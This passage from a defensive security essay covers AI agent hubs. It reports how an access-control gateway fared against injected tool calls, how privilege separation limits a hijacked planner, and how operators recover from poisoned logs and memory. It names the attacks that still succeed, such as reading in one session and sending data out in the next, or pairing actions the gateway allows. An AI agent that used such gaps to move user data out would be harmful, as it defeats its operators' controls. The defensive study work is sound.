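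A defence can do well in a test just because the model ignores the attack. To rule this out, Muruaga let the agent start each AgentDojo task normally and waited for its first legitimate tool call. The test software then inserted the exact call the attacker wanted, as if the model had produced it. Every attack therefore reached the gateway, whether or not the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, would have resisted it.

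| Attacker's aim | Success without APC | Success with APC |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data out | 75–100%, depending on the type of work | 0% |
| Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating records, such as calendar entries or scheduled payments | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Some attacks failed even without APC because the inserted call came before the agent had the data it needed.

Attacks got past APC in 18 of the 609 combinations of task and attack tested. In 14 of them, the attacker's action was of the same type as the user's task, such as creating a calendar event. The other four combined reading with deleting, a pair that Muruaga hadn't banned. On InjecAgent, APC blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but 39.9% succeeded after Muruaga removed one pair from the list of banned pairs. Even with the full list, 60.4% of InjecAgent's other attacks succeeded, because each needed only one action and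 that action was within the agent's scope.

APC also made the agent less useful. In tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of user tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when APC refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person gave the approvals.

APC tracks combinations only within one session, and Muruaga confirmed that an attacker can read data in one session and send it in the next. A hub with a central memory makes this easy, unless the gateway treats reading that memory as reading confidential data. Muruaga tried 23 attacks in which the attacker had full knowledge of APC, but no outside team has tested APC.

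### Splitting the hub

Besides using scopes to limit what the hub may do, designers can split it into parts so that an attacker who breaks one part gains less. A precedent is Xen, a hypervisor, which is a program that runs many customers' virtual machines on one computer. Xen is small, but it depends on a privileged control virtual machine for drivers, storage, networking and administration.

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Colp, Nanavati and colleagues, 2011) examined 23 reported Xen flaws that a customer's machine could exploit, and found 21 in the control machine's services and only two in the hypervisor. The paper's system, Xoar, divides the control machine into nine kinds of smaller virtual machine, each with only the privileges it needs. Xoar destroys the start-up components before any customer's machine runs and regularly restarts several others from a clean copy. It also separates the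 program that handles configuration requests from the data it works on, so an attacker has to compromise both. Xoar keeps all of Xen's functions with little loss of speed.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) divides an agent's control software in a similar way. A planner proposes an action, a policy gate made of ordinary code approves or refuses it, an executor runs only what the gate approved, and an auditor reviews the log. The attack success rate fell from 98.3% to 7.7%, and the system wrongly refused 11.1% of harmless tasks. Much of the protection came from the underlying operating-system sandbox, since 30.8% of attacks succeeded without it.

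Suppose the example assistant's hub consisted of five parts with separate privileges. The table shows what an attacker could do after taking over one of them.

| Part | What the split prevents | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Copying credentials, changing permissions, deleting the log | Propose any call the gate allows |
| Memory service | Calling tools | Read the user's stored data or change John's address |
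| Policy gate | Copying credentials | Approve any call that another part proposes |
| Credential proxy | Changing the policy or the log | Use every credential it holds |
| Log | Calling tools | Hide what happened |

Splitting the hub into separate parts works best against theft and tampering. It does little when hostile text leads the planner to make a harmful tool call that the policy allows, because the other parts are then working as designed.

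*Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* (2026) argues that separate checking programs without a language model would also stop a compromised orchestrator from approving its own work, provided the orchestrator can't tamper with the logs. The programs and the orchestrator must have separate privileges, which is the condition Pirch and colleagues set for moving functions out of an agent's core.

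### The new centre

One objection is that these remedies only move the hub's authority elsewhere. The vault now holds every credential the hub once held. Muruaga assumes that nobody can break into APC's policy engine, gateway, approval service or log, or forge its signatures. Anyone who stole APC's signing key could grant any agent any scope, and anyone with the secret key of Dantuluri and Sundi's broker could make valid tokens. Xoar still relies on the hypervisor.

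But the new centre can be a much better place for that trust. APC's reference implementation has about 2,500 lines of code, Jing's has 1,635 and the broker has about 160. None of them uses a language model to make decisions, so an attacker can't sway those decisions with the wording of an email, and the same call under the same conditions always gets the same result. Such code is also easier to test and verify. The broker rejected all 200,000 forged tokens that Dantuluri and Sundi tried.

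This reply is weaker because Jing found four faults in the control software by running attacks against it, and none by reviewing the design. The line counts also describe prototypes. VotalAI, where Dantuluri and Sundi work, sells a product based on the same principles. The product includes an identity service, a gateway built from several existing products, a store of cached policies and an administration website. Much of that would be in the TCB, along with the operating system underneath. The reply is weakest for Noyan's permission model, which is a language model that reads text an attacker might influence.

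The trade-off still seems worthwhile if the hub stays small and receives only structured requests. Designers can also avoid putting everything in the hub. If the credentials and signing key are on separate systems and the mail service enforces its own rule about recipients, an attacker who compromises the gateway still can't send the report to a stranger.

### Recovery

After discovering that an attacker has controlled the hub, its operator has to cut off the attacker's access before cleaning up:

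1. Stop the hub from outside.
2. Cancel its credentials, all tokens derived from them and any sessions the attacker started.
3. Replace the hub's program and settings with a known good copy.
4. Remove whatever the attacker wrote to the memory and the permission store.
5. Issue new credentials.

The second step is easier with a broker like Dantuluri and Sundi's, where cancelling a token also cancels every token derived from it. Short-lived tokens help if the operator misses a copy. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends but doesn't require them.

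Anthropic's hosted service makes the third step easier because it keeps the session log outside the coordinating program. Anthropic describes this as a way to recover from crashes, since a new copy of the program can read the log and continue from the last event. After an attack, however, the log may contain the text that hijacked the first copy, and the new copy would read it too, so operators have to inspect or discard the log before restarting the session.

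Restoring an old copy can also bring back old permissions. Agent libOS, Zhang's runtime for agents, limits restored permissions to those that are still valid, so a permission cancelled since the copy was made stays cancelled. If a crash leaves it unclear whether a tool call went through, the runtime marks the result as unknown and doesn't repeat the call, because repeating it might send a payment twice. Some effects outside the system still can't be undone, such as sending an email to a stranger.

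Cleaning the memory is the hardest step, because an operator can easily delete too much or too little. In *MemSecBench* (2026), 86.3% of successfully poisoned cases passed a check that the harmful memory was gone, but only 62.5% passed a check that the harmless memories had survived.

Records of where each memory came from make this easier. *memorywire* (2026) reports that these records and rollback to an earlier state worked best in a test with 30 hostile entries. A filter for suspicious content scored 0.036, where doing nothing scores 0. The same researchers developed the memory format and the test, so their comparison needs independent confirmation.

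Few other designs address recovery. *Always-On Agents*, a June 2026 survey, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works on agents with persistent state. None of them reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required.
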